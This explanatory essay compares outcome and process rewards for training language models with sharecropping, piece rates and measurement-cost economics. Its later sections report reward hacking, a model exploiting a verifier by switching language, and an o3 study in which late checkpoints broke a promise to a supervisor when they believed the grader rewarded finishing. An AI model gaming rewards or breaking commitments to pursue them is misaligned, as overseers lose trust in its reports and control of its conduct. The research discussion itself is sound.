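# Paying a model for results or for steps: choosing by what each costs to measure

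## What it means to reward results or steps

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try a task many times, giving each try a numerical reward, and shifting the model towards the behaviour that earned high rewards. AI developers use it to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, better at mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps. They have to decide what to reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final result of a try, while a process reward scores the individual steps that led there, so the two can rate the same piece of work differently.

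Jo is reading a 210-page book at a steady pace. She is at page 90 now and was at page 60 an hour ago. How many more hours will the book take her? The answer is 4. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a paper on which attempts a model should learn from, includes a language model's solution that reaches 4 by way of a mistake. Spread over five steps, it runs:

1. Jo is at page 90 of a 210-page book.
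2. She has 210 − 90 = 120 pages left.
3. In the past hour she read 60 − 90 = −30 pages.
4. Her pace is 30 pages an hour.
5. She needs 120 ÷ 30 = 4 hours.

Step 3 subtracts the wrong way round, so Jo has read minus thirty pages. Step 4 drops the minus sign without explanation, and the final answer is correct. An overseer is the person, team or system that decides what to reward. If the overseer gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, this attempt earns 1, the same as a flawless one. If the overseer instead gives 1 for each correct step, the attempt earns 4 out of 5, losing the point for step 3.

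Write R for the total reward of an attempt, r for the mark on whatever the overseer measures, and T for the number of steps. Then:

Outcome reward: R = r(final result)

Process reward: R = r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + r(step T), or Σ r(step t)

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes both rewards in this form.

The score of 4 out of 5 depends on what counts as a correct step. Step 4 is true on its own, but it does not follow from step 3. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark the first step with a major mistake, and counted that step and all later ones as incorrect. By that rule, Jo's attempt earns 2. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied together the estimated probabilities that each step was correct, so one obvious mistake moves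 the score of the whole attempt towards zero. Uesato and colleagues also treated the line stating the final answer as a step, so a process reward can cover the result as well as the steps leading to it.

Models also reach right answers by wrong methods in much harder mathematics. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the solutions of a small model trained with outcome rewards and sorted the faults behind its correct answers into six kinds. One kind is numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is correct. In another, the error doesn't affect the final answer, as when a solution finds x = −5 instead of 5 and the question asks only for the absolute value. The most frequent kind was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x =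 0.

The same team then collected 32 questions on which the small model's correct answers had all come from faulty reasoning, and gave them to stronger models. They found faulty reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Those rates are higher than in ordinary use because the team chose questions prone to this problem. Newer models have since replaced both systems.

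### How a reward changes a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains reinforcement learning with a thermostat learning to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, because that leads to more reward than turning it off. It is never given the correct action, only a reward after it acts.

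Training a language model follows the same loop with two differences. The model has already learned from a great deal of text, so its early attempts are far from random. It also usually gets one reward for its whole response, while the thermostat gets one at every moment. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes the usual cycle. The training program draws a question, and the model writes several solutions. A checking procedure gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, so that solutions like the rewarded ones become more likely and the others less likely.

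A common training method decides how far each attempt moves the model by comparing it with a group of attempts at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes versions of this method for both kinds of reward. For an outcome reward, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It applies the resulting number to every part of the attempt, making the text more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

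Suppose a model makes four attempts at Jo's problem. Two are flawless, one contains the backwards subtraction, and one is correct until it divides wrongly at step 5. The outcome rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives all three attempts that end in 4 a push of +0.58. This makes every step in those attempts more likely, including the backwards subtraction.

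The process version standardises the marks of all twenty steps together. It then pushes each step by the sum of the standardised marks from that step to the end of the attempt. With 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the four attempts come out like this:

| Attempt | Push on every step, outcome reward | Push on steps 1 to 5, process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless (two of these) | +0.58 | +1.67, +1.33, +1.00, +0.67, +0.33 |
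| Wrong step 3, right answer | +0.58 | −1.67, −2.00, −2.33, +0.67, +0.33 |
| Wrong step 5, wrong answer | −1.73 | −1.67, −2.00, −2.33, −2.67, −3.00 |

The process reward changes the push on the bad subtraction from positive to negative, as an overseer who cares about sound reasoning would want. But steps 1 and 2 of the same attempt also get a negative push, even though they are correct, because in this method the push on each step depends on what comes after it.

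### Three choices that people run together

People arguing about outcome and process rewards often mix up what the overseer measures, who or what does the measuring, and what the score is for. An overseer can decide each of these separately.

The overseer measures either a result or a step. In mathematics, a step is a line of working. For a model that acts on a computer, it may be a tool call or a dialogue turn, both of which the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts among the things that a process reward can score. The distinction between results and steps is not always clear. Lambert points out that one can label a step by letting the model finish the attempt from that point and recording whether it ends well, so the step's label comes from results. Some models that learned only from right and wrong final answers give a score after every word.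 Each score is a forecast of the result, though it can look like a grade for a step.

A person, a program or another model can do the measuring. A verifier is a procedure, such as an answer key, a software test suite or a proof checker, that accepts or rejects a final result. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, that most open reasoning models now rely on rewards from verifiers. These models have published weights and work through a problem at length before answering. Verifier rewards are appealing partly because they take little computation and need no human labels.

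No such program exists to check steps written in ordinary language. Lightman and colleagues could check final answers automatically but had to hire people to label each step as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step was correct and moved towards the solution, while a neutral step was correct and reasonable but made no progress. They then trained a model to predict the labels. Researchers call this a process reward model, though "step scorer" is a plainer name.

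It is easy to conclude that programs check results and people check steps, but every pairing exists:

| | Measuring the result | Measuring the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A rater compares two complete responses | A labeller marks each line of a solution |
| Program | An answer key, test suite or proof checker | A proof checker accepts or rejects each move in a formal proof |
| Model | A language model compares an answer with a reference | A step scorer |

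The hardest part of reading the evidence is telling how the score was used. A score can train the model, as in the four attempts above, or it can pick the best of several attempts without changing the model. Lightman and colleagues used scores only to pick. A fixed model wrote many solutions to each problem, the scorers ranked them, and the team counted how often the top-ranked solution had the right answer. They said they did not try to improve the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread on this point because it credits the result to a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The team used the step labels to train the scorer, not the model that wrote the solutions.

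Uesato and colleagues used scorers both to pick among finished solutions and to train the model. For picking, the model wrote 96 solutions to a problem and a scorer helped choose one. For training with a step scorer, the model proposed 96 versions of the next step, and the program kept the one with the highest score before moving on to the following step. The model then learned to imitate the solutions built this way. The 2022 and 2023 papers are the best-known comparisons of the two kinds of feedback, and they reached different conclusions. This difference should be read with care because only the 2022 paper, by Uesato and colleagues, used process rewards to train the model.

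A scorer used only to pick among attempts does damage when one of them happens to exploit a gap in its scoring, a risk that grows with the number of attempts. In training, the model moves towards whatever scores well, so it becomes more likely to exploit the gap. Gupta and Joshi make this point about verifiers: training optimises what the verifier rewards, not what its designer intended, and the verifier's errors end up in the model's behaviour. Earning reward in ways that the overseer would reject on full inspection is usually called reward hacking. Good results from picking are therefore weak evidence that the same scorer would be safe to train against.

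### Which measurement to buy

Judging how good a result or a step is takes money, labour, computation and time, which together make up its measurement cost. The judgement can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a checker that compares text and may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". People who check steps also make mistakes. One of Uesato and colleagues' annotators faulted a solution for containing a blank line, though the researchers considered the solution correct. Their raters also had trouble judging whether a solution with the right answer was sound throughout. Pairs of raters agreed 87% of the time, but most such solutions are sound, so much of that agreement would arise by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

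Whether the answer key made an error on Jo's problem depends on what the overseer wanted. The score of 1 was right if the aim was a correct number, but if it was valid reasoning, the 1 was, in Gupta and Joshi's terms, a false positive, a reward for work that did not deserve it. Valid reasoning is the natural aim for a tutoring program, since a pupil who copies step 3 will get the next problem wrong. A correct number may be enough for a calculation that nobody will read.

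In 2022, the research organisation Ought argued for rewarding steps. The same year, Uesato and colleagues offered a rule of thumb that feedback on outcomes tends to suit tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and feedback on the process suits the rest. The rule is a sensible start, but most tasks have a measure of success that is somewhat reliable and partly complete, and the rule doesn't account for what each kind of checking costs. Both measurements cost something and both can be wrong, so an overseer has to weigh cost and error when choosing between them.

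Landlords and employers face the same question when they choose between paying for a crop or finished piece and paying for days or hours of work. They have to weigh the cost of measuring output against the cost of watching the labour, and consider what goes wrong when they measure either one badly.

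## How landlords and employers choose between paying for output and paying for input

A landowner who does not want to grow her own wheat can make several kinds of deal with a farmer. She can hire him by the day and keep the crop, charge him a fixed rent and let him keep it, or sign a share contract, which divides the crop between them in fixed proportions, most often half and half. Factory owners make a similar choice between an hourly wage, which pays for time, and a piece rate, which pays a set amount for each unit a worker produces.

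The economist Alfred Marshall explained in 1890 that a farmer who hands over half of what his work brings in will only do work that brings in at least twice the pay he would accept for it. Suppose an extra day of weeding would add $15 to the crop and the farmer would do it for $10. The weeding is worth doing, but under a half share he would get only $7.50 for it, so he doesn't do it.

### How pay sets effort

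Lazear (1986), in *Incentive Contracts*, fits all these arrangements into one small model. Output is the sum of effort and luck:

Q = E + v

Here Q is output, in units that sell for $1 each, E is the worker's effort, and v is luck, such as the weather. It is simplest to assume that luck averages out to zero. Effort has a cost to the worker, C(E), which is the amount of money that would just make up for the trouble. The worker knows how pay depends on output and effort, and keeps working harder until the next bit of effort costs as much as it adds to pay:

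marginal cost of effort, C′(E) = marginal pay for effort

Each additional unit of effort produces one more unit of output, worth $1. The owner and worker therefore have the most to divide if the worker keeps adding effort until its marginal cost reaches $1. A contract is efficient if it leads the worker to stop at that point.

Suppose effort E costs E²/2, so its marginal cost is E. The efficient effort is then 1, which produces an average output of 1 at a cost of 0.5 and leaves a surplus of 0.5. Ghatak's (2015) lecture notes, *Notes on Theories of Sharecropping Tenancy and their Empirical Implications*, use the same cost multiplied by a constant for how hard the work is.

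Under a half share, one more unit of effort adds only $0.50 to the farmer's pay, so he stops at an effort of 0.5. Output then averages 0.5 and the effort costs him 0.125. That leaves a surplus of 0.375, which is a quarter less than the maximum possible, even though nobody has cheated.

A fixed rent restores the output lost under the half share. The farmer keeps every extra unit he grows, so he works until the marginal cost is $1. If the rent is 0.3, he has 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 left, compared with 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 under the half share. The landowner gets 0.3 instead of 0.25, so both gain.

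A piece rate of $1 per unit has the same effect on effort. An employer who provides a machine can't afford to pay out the full value of the output, but she can charge the worker a fixed amount for using the machine. This charge doesn't reduce the worker's effort, because it is the same however much the worker produces. Cutting the piece rate would also cover her costs, but the worker would try less hard.

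Paying for effort works just as well if the employer can see it. Lazear imagines a job in which it is easy to measure the calories a worker burns but impossible to separate one worker's output from everyone else's. At $1 per unit of effort, the worker again stops where the marginal cost is $1, and the employer doesn't have to measure output.

| Contract | What the owner has to measure | Effort | Average surplus |
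|---|---|---|---|
| Half share | The crop | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Fixed rent | Nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Piece rate of $1, less a fixed charge | Output | 1 | 0.5 |
| $1 per unit of effort | Effort | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fixed wage with no check on effort | Attendance | 0 | 0 |

The surpluses in the table don't subtract the cost of measuring. If a half share is the only alternative, seeing effort perfectly is worth at most 0.125 to the two parties together, the difference between 0.5 and 0.375, so a foreman who costs more than that leaves them worse off than the half share would.

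Paying for effort also protects the worker from luck. Suppose the weather adds 0.5 to the crop in a good year and subtracts 0.5 in a bad one. After paying a rent of 0.3 and allowing for the cost of his effort, the farmer ends up with 0.7 in a good year and −0.3 in a bad one. If he instead earns $1 per unit of effort, less a fixed 0.3, he ends up with 0.2 every year and the landowner bears the gains and losses from the weather. A farmer who dislikes risk would prefer this, and he would work just as hard.

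The last row of the table illustrates the usual complaint about hourly wages, which give people a reason to put in the hours but no reason to do much during them. Lazear replies that the strength of this complaint depends on how closely hours follow effort. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear 1996) points out that employers usually add a minimum standard and fire people who keep falling below it. If all workers were alike, this would be enough, and the employer in the example could demand an effort of 1 and pay a little over 0.5. But workers differ, so a single standard is too high for the least able and too low for the most able.

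Fixed rents and piece rates have faults that the equation leaves out. A tenant who can leave next year has little reason to fertilise the soil. Selling him the land would solve that, but he may not have the money, the business skill or the willingness to take the risk. A worker on piece rates may rush and neglect quality if the employer counts only quantity.

Employers can also measure output more cheaply by comparing workers. Ranking two salespeople by sales may be easier than working out exactly how much each sold. The comparison also removes the effect of shared luck, such as a slump that hurts everyone's sales. A training program removes the effect of a question's difficulty in much the same way when it subtracts the average reward for a group of attempts at that question from each attempt's reward. The drawback of comparing workers is that one can also come first by making a colleague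 do badly.

### Why employees earn wages and separate firms sell goods

In Lazear's model, workers put in the same effort whether the owner measures output perfectly or effort perfectly, so the owner might as well pay for whichever is cheaper to measure. Barzel's *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (1982) used this difference in measurement cost to explain why some people are employees and others run their own businesses.

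His starting point is that buyers often measure one thing because what they want is hard to measure. A shopper who wants orange juice can weigh an orange easily and accurately, but the skin hides how much juice is inside. The seller may know more about the orange than the shopper and can profit from that.

Three people who make chairs could each run a separate business. One would cut the wood, the next would buy the pieces and join them, and the last would buy the unfinished chair, varnish it and sell it. Industries in Birmingham had many one-man firms like this in the 1860s. Nobody would have to watch the others for slacking, because each would earn only the value they added. But the last person would have to judge an unfinished chair before buying it. Once the glue has dried, a weak joint may look like a strong one, and watching the joiner work could be cheaper than testing the joint.

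That alone doesn't require the varnisher to employ the joiner. A buyer can inspect a separate firm's work in progress, as airlines do when they send engineers to Boeing to check aircraft under construction. But if cut wood is also hard to assess, the varnisher has to watch both the cutter and the joiner. The joiner has already watched the cutter, but the varnisher can't take the joiner's word because the joiner has something to gain from exaggerating how good the wood is. With ten stages, the later businesses would all be checking the earlier ones. A single organisation can watch each person once, and Barzel suggests that this is one reason firms exist.

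On this account, employees earn wages because their employer can measure their input more cheaply than their output. If their output were easy to measure, they would have a strong reason to work for themselves. Separate firms trade with each other at the points where output is easy to measure, and the stages between those points stay inside one firm. For example, Barzel predicts that canned salmon will change owners more often than fresh salmon before it reaches the consumer, because its quality changes less.

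Measuring input instead of output works only if the person measuring understands how the input leads to the output. An employer who doesn't know how to make a strong joint can watch a joiner glue one and see that the joiner is busy, but can't tell whether the work is good.

Barzel supported his argument with everyday observations and did not test it systematically. *Firms' Choice of Method of Pay* (1990) tests a closely related idea with wage data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected by industry. The study compares piece rates with two kinds of pay that do not depend on a count of output: merit pay, which follows a supervisor's judgement, and standard rates, which depend on the job and perhaps on seniority. It treats firms as weighing the gain from linking pay more precisely to performance against the cost of measuring or judging that performance. The data mostly confirmed the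 resulting predictions, and they are more direct evidence on wages and piece rates than studies of farm leases can provide.

Someone also has to take whatever is left after the agreed payments, and economists call that person the residual claimant. On a farm, this is the farmer if he pays a fixed rent, or the landowner if she hires labourers by the day. In Barzel's account, an employer who pays for input has to be the residual claimant, because the workers' pay does not vary with the value of what they make.

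Khalil and Lawarree (1995), in *Input versus Output Monitoring*, asked what an owner would prefer to monitor, given who keeps the residual. In their model, monitoring input is more efficient for the owner if the owner keeps the residual, and monitoring output is more efficient if the worker keeps it. An owner who can choose both will monitor input and keep the residual. The landowner with day labourers fits this pattern, because she keeps the harvest and watches the work. This result is theoretical, and an owner would still have a good reason to weigh the harvest if that were far cheaper than following workers around a field.

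### Why landlords share crops

Many landlords and farmers have used a half share, which is odd if it wastes a quarter of the surplus. The standard explanation is that a share contract is a compromise between giving the farmer a reason to work and protecting him from risk. The landlord can't see how hard he works, so she has to give him a stake in the crop, but a larger stake exposes him to more bad luck, such as poor weather.

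Ghatak sets out this theory with the same equation for output. Let r measure how much the farmer dislikes risk and σ² the variance of the harvest. A share s of the crop then costs him (r/2)s²σ² in unwanted risk. If the landlord does not mind risk and the cost of effort is E²/2, the best share for the farmer is:

s = 1 / (1 + rσ²)

If there is no risk, or the farmer does not mind it, s is 1 and a fixed rent is best. If rσ² is 1/3, the farmer should get three quarters of the crop. If rσ² is 1, he should get half, because a fixed rent would produce a surplus of 0.5 but impose a risk cost of 0.5, leaving nothing. A half share produces 0.375 with a risk cost of 0.125, leaving 0.25.

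Barzel doubted that risk alone explains the choice of contract, and pointed to how authors are paid. A publisher with many books can absorb one failure far more easily than the author can. If the purpose of the contract were to spread risk, publishers would buy books outright for a lump sum, but authors usually take a royalty, which is a share of sales. Barzel's explanation is that nobody knows what a new book is worth. Publishers bidding lump sums would each have to pay for market research to estimate what sales will eventually show anyway. With a royalty, both sides can wait for the sales figures. However, the publisher will advertise less because it has to share the extra revenue with the author.

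In *The Role of Risk in Contract Choice*, Allen and Lueck (1999) tested the risk explanation on more than 4,000 farm contracts from Nebraska, South Dakota, Louisiana and British Columbia. If the explanation is right, farmers should share crops more often where harvests are less predictable, and their shares should be smaller there. Allen and Lueck measured risk by how much a crop's average yield in a county or region varied over 10 to 15 years. Differences in individual effort largely cancel out across hundreds of farms, so most of the remaining variation should come from weather and pests.

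The predictions fit the data badly. Sugarcane in Louisiana has one of the steadiest yields in the data, yet 78% of its leases were share contracts. For the three US states, Allen and Lueck ran 46 regressions of contract choice on yield variation, covering different crops and measures of risk. None showed a statistically significant increase in share contracts where yields varied more, and 11 showed a significant decrease. They ran another 46 regressions on the size of the farmer's share. Four gave a significant result in the predicted direction and 14 in the opposite direction.

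In Louisiana and British Columbia, farmers were also more likely to share crops that have futures markets. If the purpose of sharing were to spread risk, they should have been less likely to share these crops, because they could use the futures markets to protect themselves.

Allen and Lueck think that cheating and measurement explain more than risk does. A tenant who pays cash rent keeps the whole crop, so he may overwork the soil and leave the damage to the landlord. A share tenant has less reason to do this because he keeps only part of the extra crop. But he also has a reason to underreport his harvest, which is easier when yields vary a lot because he can blame the weather. On this view, share contracts should be less common for unpredictable crops, and the 11 significant results are in that direction. Most of the 46 results were not significant either way, so these regressions are strong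 evidence against the risk explanation but give only modest support to the alternative.

Pasture gives a clearer example. The table shows how farmers in the 1992 surveys held their land:

| Land | Owned by the farmer | Leased for cash | Leased for a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, Louisiana | 30% | 22% | 48% |
| Pasture, Louisiana | 74% | 23% | 3% |
| Crops, British Columbia | 76% | 15% | 9% |
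| Pasture, British Columbia | 70% | 30% | 0% |

A landlord can collect half of a wheat crop by the truckload. A pasture's product is the weight animals gain while grazing, which is hard to measure and harder to divide. Allen and Lueck suggest this is why landlords almost never lease pasture for a share. They did not measure what weighing the animals would cost, so they inferred this explanation from the pattern of leases.

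Farm machinery fits the same account. When farmers in these surveys leased equipment, they usually paid by the day or by the hours on the engine's gauge, and never with a share of the crop. The gauge shows how long the engine ran but not whether the farmer overheated it, which Allen and Lueck give as one reason farmers own nearly all their equipment.

The study compares share contracts with cash rents. Under both, the farmer's income comes from the crop, and nobody pays him for his hours. The pasture figures show that landlords avoid dividing a product that is hard to measure, and that many take a cash rent, which doesn't require them to measure it. Because the study leaves out wage contracts, the figures don't show when a landlord would hire workers and watch them instead of leasing the land.

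### What happened when the contract changed

Comparing existing contracts can also mislead because better farmers may choose different contracts from worse ones, or landlords may offer them different terms. So if farmers with larger shares grow more, the share may not be the reason.

Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues, in *Moral Hazard* (2019), got round this by assigning shares at random. They worked in Uganda with BRAC, a development organisation that rented small plots to young women who wanted to farm and gave them training and seeds. In the main season, 304 women signed contracts to keep half their crop. The researchers then divided the women's villages at random into three groups. Women in the first group kept their half share. Those in the second learned that they could keep 75%. Those in the third kept half and were promised an extra payment that did not depend on their harvest.

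The third group, who were promised an extra payment, helped separate two effects of a 75% share. The larger share gives a woman more reason to work, but she can also expect to be richer, which might change how she farms even without the incentive. If money alone made the difference, the third group should have grown more too.

Average output in the first group was worth $95 per plot, adjusted for local prices. The women with a 75% share produced $56 more, an increase of about 60%. Those with the extra payment produced only $5 more, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The larger share therefore seems to have worked as an incentive. Women who had it spent more than twice as much on fertiliser, owned more tools and planted riskier crops. The researchers found no sign that these women had damaged the soil by the end of the experiment.

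In the worked example, raising the share from 50% to 75% increases effort and output by half, which is close to the 60% increase in Uganda. The match is partly luck, because the example's cost of effort was chosen for easy arithmetic, and Burchardi and colleagues attribute about half of the real increase to greater risk-taking, which the example leaves out.

The larger share helped the tenants but not the landlord, whose part of the crop fell in value from about $48 (half of $95) to about $38 (a quarter of $151). In the worked example too, if the farmer gets a share s and there is no fixed payment, the landlord gets (1 − s) × s, which is highest when s is one half. A landlord could offer a larger share and add a fixed rent, as long as the tenant could pay it. But in discussions before the experiment, BRAC found that most potential tenants would not want a fixed rent, because they had little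 access to credit and worried about a bad harvest.

Burchardi and colleagues had trouble measuring output even in an experiment about paying for it. Tenants who owed half their crop had more reason to hide some of it than those who owed a quarter, and any of them could harvest early. So the researchers sent agriculture students to the fields shortly before the crops were ripe. The students marked out squares 1.5 metres wide, eight per acre, and estimated the harvest from every plant inside them. The researchers valued the crops at local market prices, and BRAC used the estimates to work out what each tenant owed. When the researchers used the tenants' own reports instead, the effect of letting tenants keep a larger share was much smaller.

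The experiment covered only two seasons, in a place where formal share contracts are uncommon. In the first season, the students had no usable crop estimate for 24% of the first group, but the other groups had similar gaps, and the main result held under pessimistic assumptions about the missing plots. In the second season, tenants heard about their new terms three months late.

A landlord can also keep the tenant's share the same and supervise the work more closely. *Incentives, Supervision, and Sharecropper Productivity* (Jacoby and Mansuri, 2009) uses data on how often landlords in rural Pakistan checked on their share tenants. Supervised tenants were significantly more productive than unsupervised ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences in which tenants landlords supervised. Because landlords chose whom to supervise, this is weaker evidence than random assignment would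 provide. It suggests that landlords can observe some of a tenant's effort, at a cost, and that this can make up for some of the incentive lost by sharing the crop.

The best-known evidence on wages and piece rates comes from Safelite, an American company that installs car windows. During 1994 and 1995, it moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate averaging about $20 per window, with guaranteed pay of about $11 an hour for anyone who would have earned less on the piece rate. In his 1996 paper, Lazear studied the effects of the change using the company's records on 3,707 installers.

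Installers averaged 2.69 windows per eight-hour day under hourly wages and 3.23 under the piece rate. Demand for new car windows changes with the weather and the time of year, so Lazear adjusted for the month and year and estimated the increase at 36%. When he compared each worker only with themselves, the estimate was 20%. These figures are logarithmic coefficients, which convert to increases of about 43% and 22%. Most of the remaining gain came from changes in who worked there, as productive installers became more likely to stay and the company could attract more of them.

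Safelite had brought in new managers before it changed the pay, and their other changes might have raised output. Installers moved to the piece rate at different times, which helped Lazear separate the effect of the pay from the effect of those changes. He also checked whether installers had worked harder only because the pay scheme was new. If so, the gain should have faded, but it grew during workers' first year on the piece rate.

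After the change, pay for the same worker rose by about 10%, roughly half as much as that worker's output, and the company's average labour cost per window fell from $44 to $35. These figures exclude the cost of the computer system that counted the windows. Safelite had installed it mainly to manage stock and reduce delays, so using it to set pay cost relatively little extra. A company that had to build such a system just to pay piece rates would have had less reason to adopt them.

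Safelite could also catch most bad work cheaply. A badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon, and the company knew who had installed it. That installer had to replace it in their own time and pay for the new glass before taking on any more paid jobs. Lazear thinks companies that still pay by the hour are probably those for which measuring output would cost more than it would gain them.

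## Setting up the comparison when the worker is a model

Safelite's installers earned about 10% more once the company paid them by the window. A language model's reward is only a number, so giving a 1 costs the developer no more than giving a 0. The developer pays only to run the model and to measure how good its results or steps are.

Much of the economics of effort doesn't apply to a model, because it earns no wage. A farmer on a half share stops weeding early, but a model has no tiredness or spare time to weigh against its reward. Halving the farmer's share halved his effort, but training can be unaffected when every reward is halved. The four attempts at Jo's problem earned 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the overseer gave 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead, the average and the standard deviation would halve too, so the program would still push the first three attempts by +0.58 and the last by −1.73.

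A model also can't turn down the job. Some of Safelite's extra output came from productive installers joining or staying, but a developer gets no such benefit from changing a model's reward.

A fixed rent has no direct counterpart, because a model can't keep the harvest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest a rough one. Economists sometimes describe a fixed rent as selling the firm to the worker, who then has a stake in everything that affects its profits. For a model, that would mean a reward covering everything the developer cares about. A system that tags photographs on a social network might earn reward for the size of the network and its advertising revenue, and lose some for bad publicity. This reward would be much harder to measure than the accuracy of the tags, because tags are only one of many things that affect a network's revenue.

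### Noisy rewards slow learning

A model doesn't dislike risk, so r is 0 in the formula for the farmer's best share, 1/(1 + rσ²), and the best share is 1 however unpredictable the results are. There is then no need to compromise between incentives and insurance. Allen and Lueck's study of leases had already cast doubt on how much that compromise explains about leases on farms.

Luck still has a cost, because it makes the reward less informative. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect of a verifier that makes random mistakes. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1, a gap of 0.7. With a perfect verifier the gap would be 1. In general, the gap is:

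J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

In their model, as long as J is above 0, the model being trained ends up as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier, but it learns more slowly the smaller J is. If J is 0, as when the verifier marks answers at random, the model learns nothing. If J is below 0, wrong answers get more reward than right ones and the model gets worse. The team saw the same change from improving to getting worse around J = 0 when they deliberately corrupted the rewards while training a small model to write Python programs.

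Rejecting right answers slows training especially near the end. According to the same theory, doubling the number of updates at that stage cuts the share of wrong answers to a quarter of what it was if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only to half if it sometimes does.

Modest random errors in the reward seem tolerable in practice. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write short programs and corrupted the rewards for groups of attempts. With noise of up to 20%, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of its score with clean rewards, and at 30% it was within about two. They don't claim that this result generalizes, and their confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Gupta and Joshi add that random errors lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed, because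 the model can't train longer to catch up.

Errors that follow a pattern affect training differently from random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes training with a verifier that rejected every answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly everything, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at the task. If a verifier instead rejects every answer to questions on one subject, the model can't learn from those questions, whatever it writes. Gupta and Joshi compared 58 studies and concluded that how often a verifier errs matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. A model can learn to cause false positives, so they aren't like good weather, which a farmer can't control.

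### Attempts can restart from the same point

A landlord can't rerun June without the weeding to see whether it helped, but a developer training a model can do something very close to that. If the work consists only of text, the training program can feed the first part of an attempt back to the model and let it continue from there.

*VinePPO* (2024) used this to put a value on each step by averaging the outcome rewards of several continuations from the same point. Suppose nine out of ten continuations from the end of step 2 of Jo's problem reach the right answer, but only six out of ten from the end of step 3. Step 3 has lowered the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.6, so its value is −0.3, and the overseer needs only an answer key to measure it.

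The method can't detect a mistake that does no harm to the answer. If the model nearly always drops the minus sign at step 4, as it did in the original attempt, step 3 will lose little or no credit for its backwards subtraction.

Restarting is harder when a model acts on a computer. It may have deleted files or installed programs, and cutting text from its history doesn't reverse that. The training system has to restore the files and the running programs together. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this in 1.86 milliseconds on average by saving only what has changed between steps. Two existing systems took more than 400 milliseconds on the same work. DeltaBox can also start 64 attempts from one saved state, taking roughly 0.5 to 5 milliseconds for each.

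Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), who built a similar system, point out in *BunshinRL* that restoring a workspace can't undo anything the model did outside it, such as sending an email.

Copied workspaces also remove a drawback of comparing workers, which is that a worker can come first by making a colleague do badly. When a training program compares attempts, each normally runs in its own isolated workspace, so it can't interfere with the others.

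### The reward changes the worker

An installer on a piece rate would have less reason to hurry if the company went back to hourly pay. A model gets no reward when people use it after training, so any effect of the reward has to be in its parameters by then.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that it is a mistake to think of reward as something the model works for. Suppose an overseer rewards a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led it to do that, so it becomes more inclined to put rubbish in bins. Being rewarded during training doesn't show that the robot wants reward, just as being trained in a blue room wouldn't show that it wants blue walls.

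Turner had not analysed training that starts from a language model. This matters because language models have already been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models act on what they believe earns reward. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version. One copy learned, from invented documents, that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse.

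The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The results were:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version behaved much more like a worker who has studied the pay scheme. That counts against reading Turner's argument as a guarantee that models will ignore rewards. The experiment can't show whether the model valued reward for its own sake or sought it for some other purpose. The trend appeared on only some of the tasks the team tried.

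A badly chosen reward can affect behaviour well beyond the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication of this effect, in which models that learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning also behaved worse on separate tests of misalignment (acting against what developers intend). Training on tasks that were harder to hack reduced the problem. The economics of pay gives little guidance here, because a piece rate that tempts an installer to rush the glue is unlikely to make the same person dishonest about other things.

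### Doubts about the principal-agent comparison

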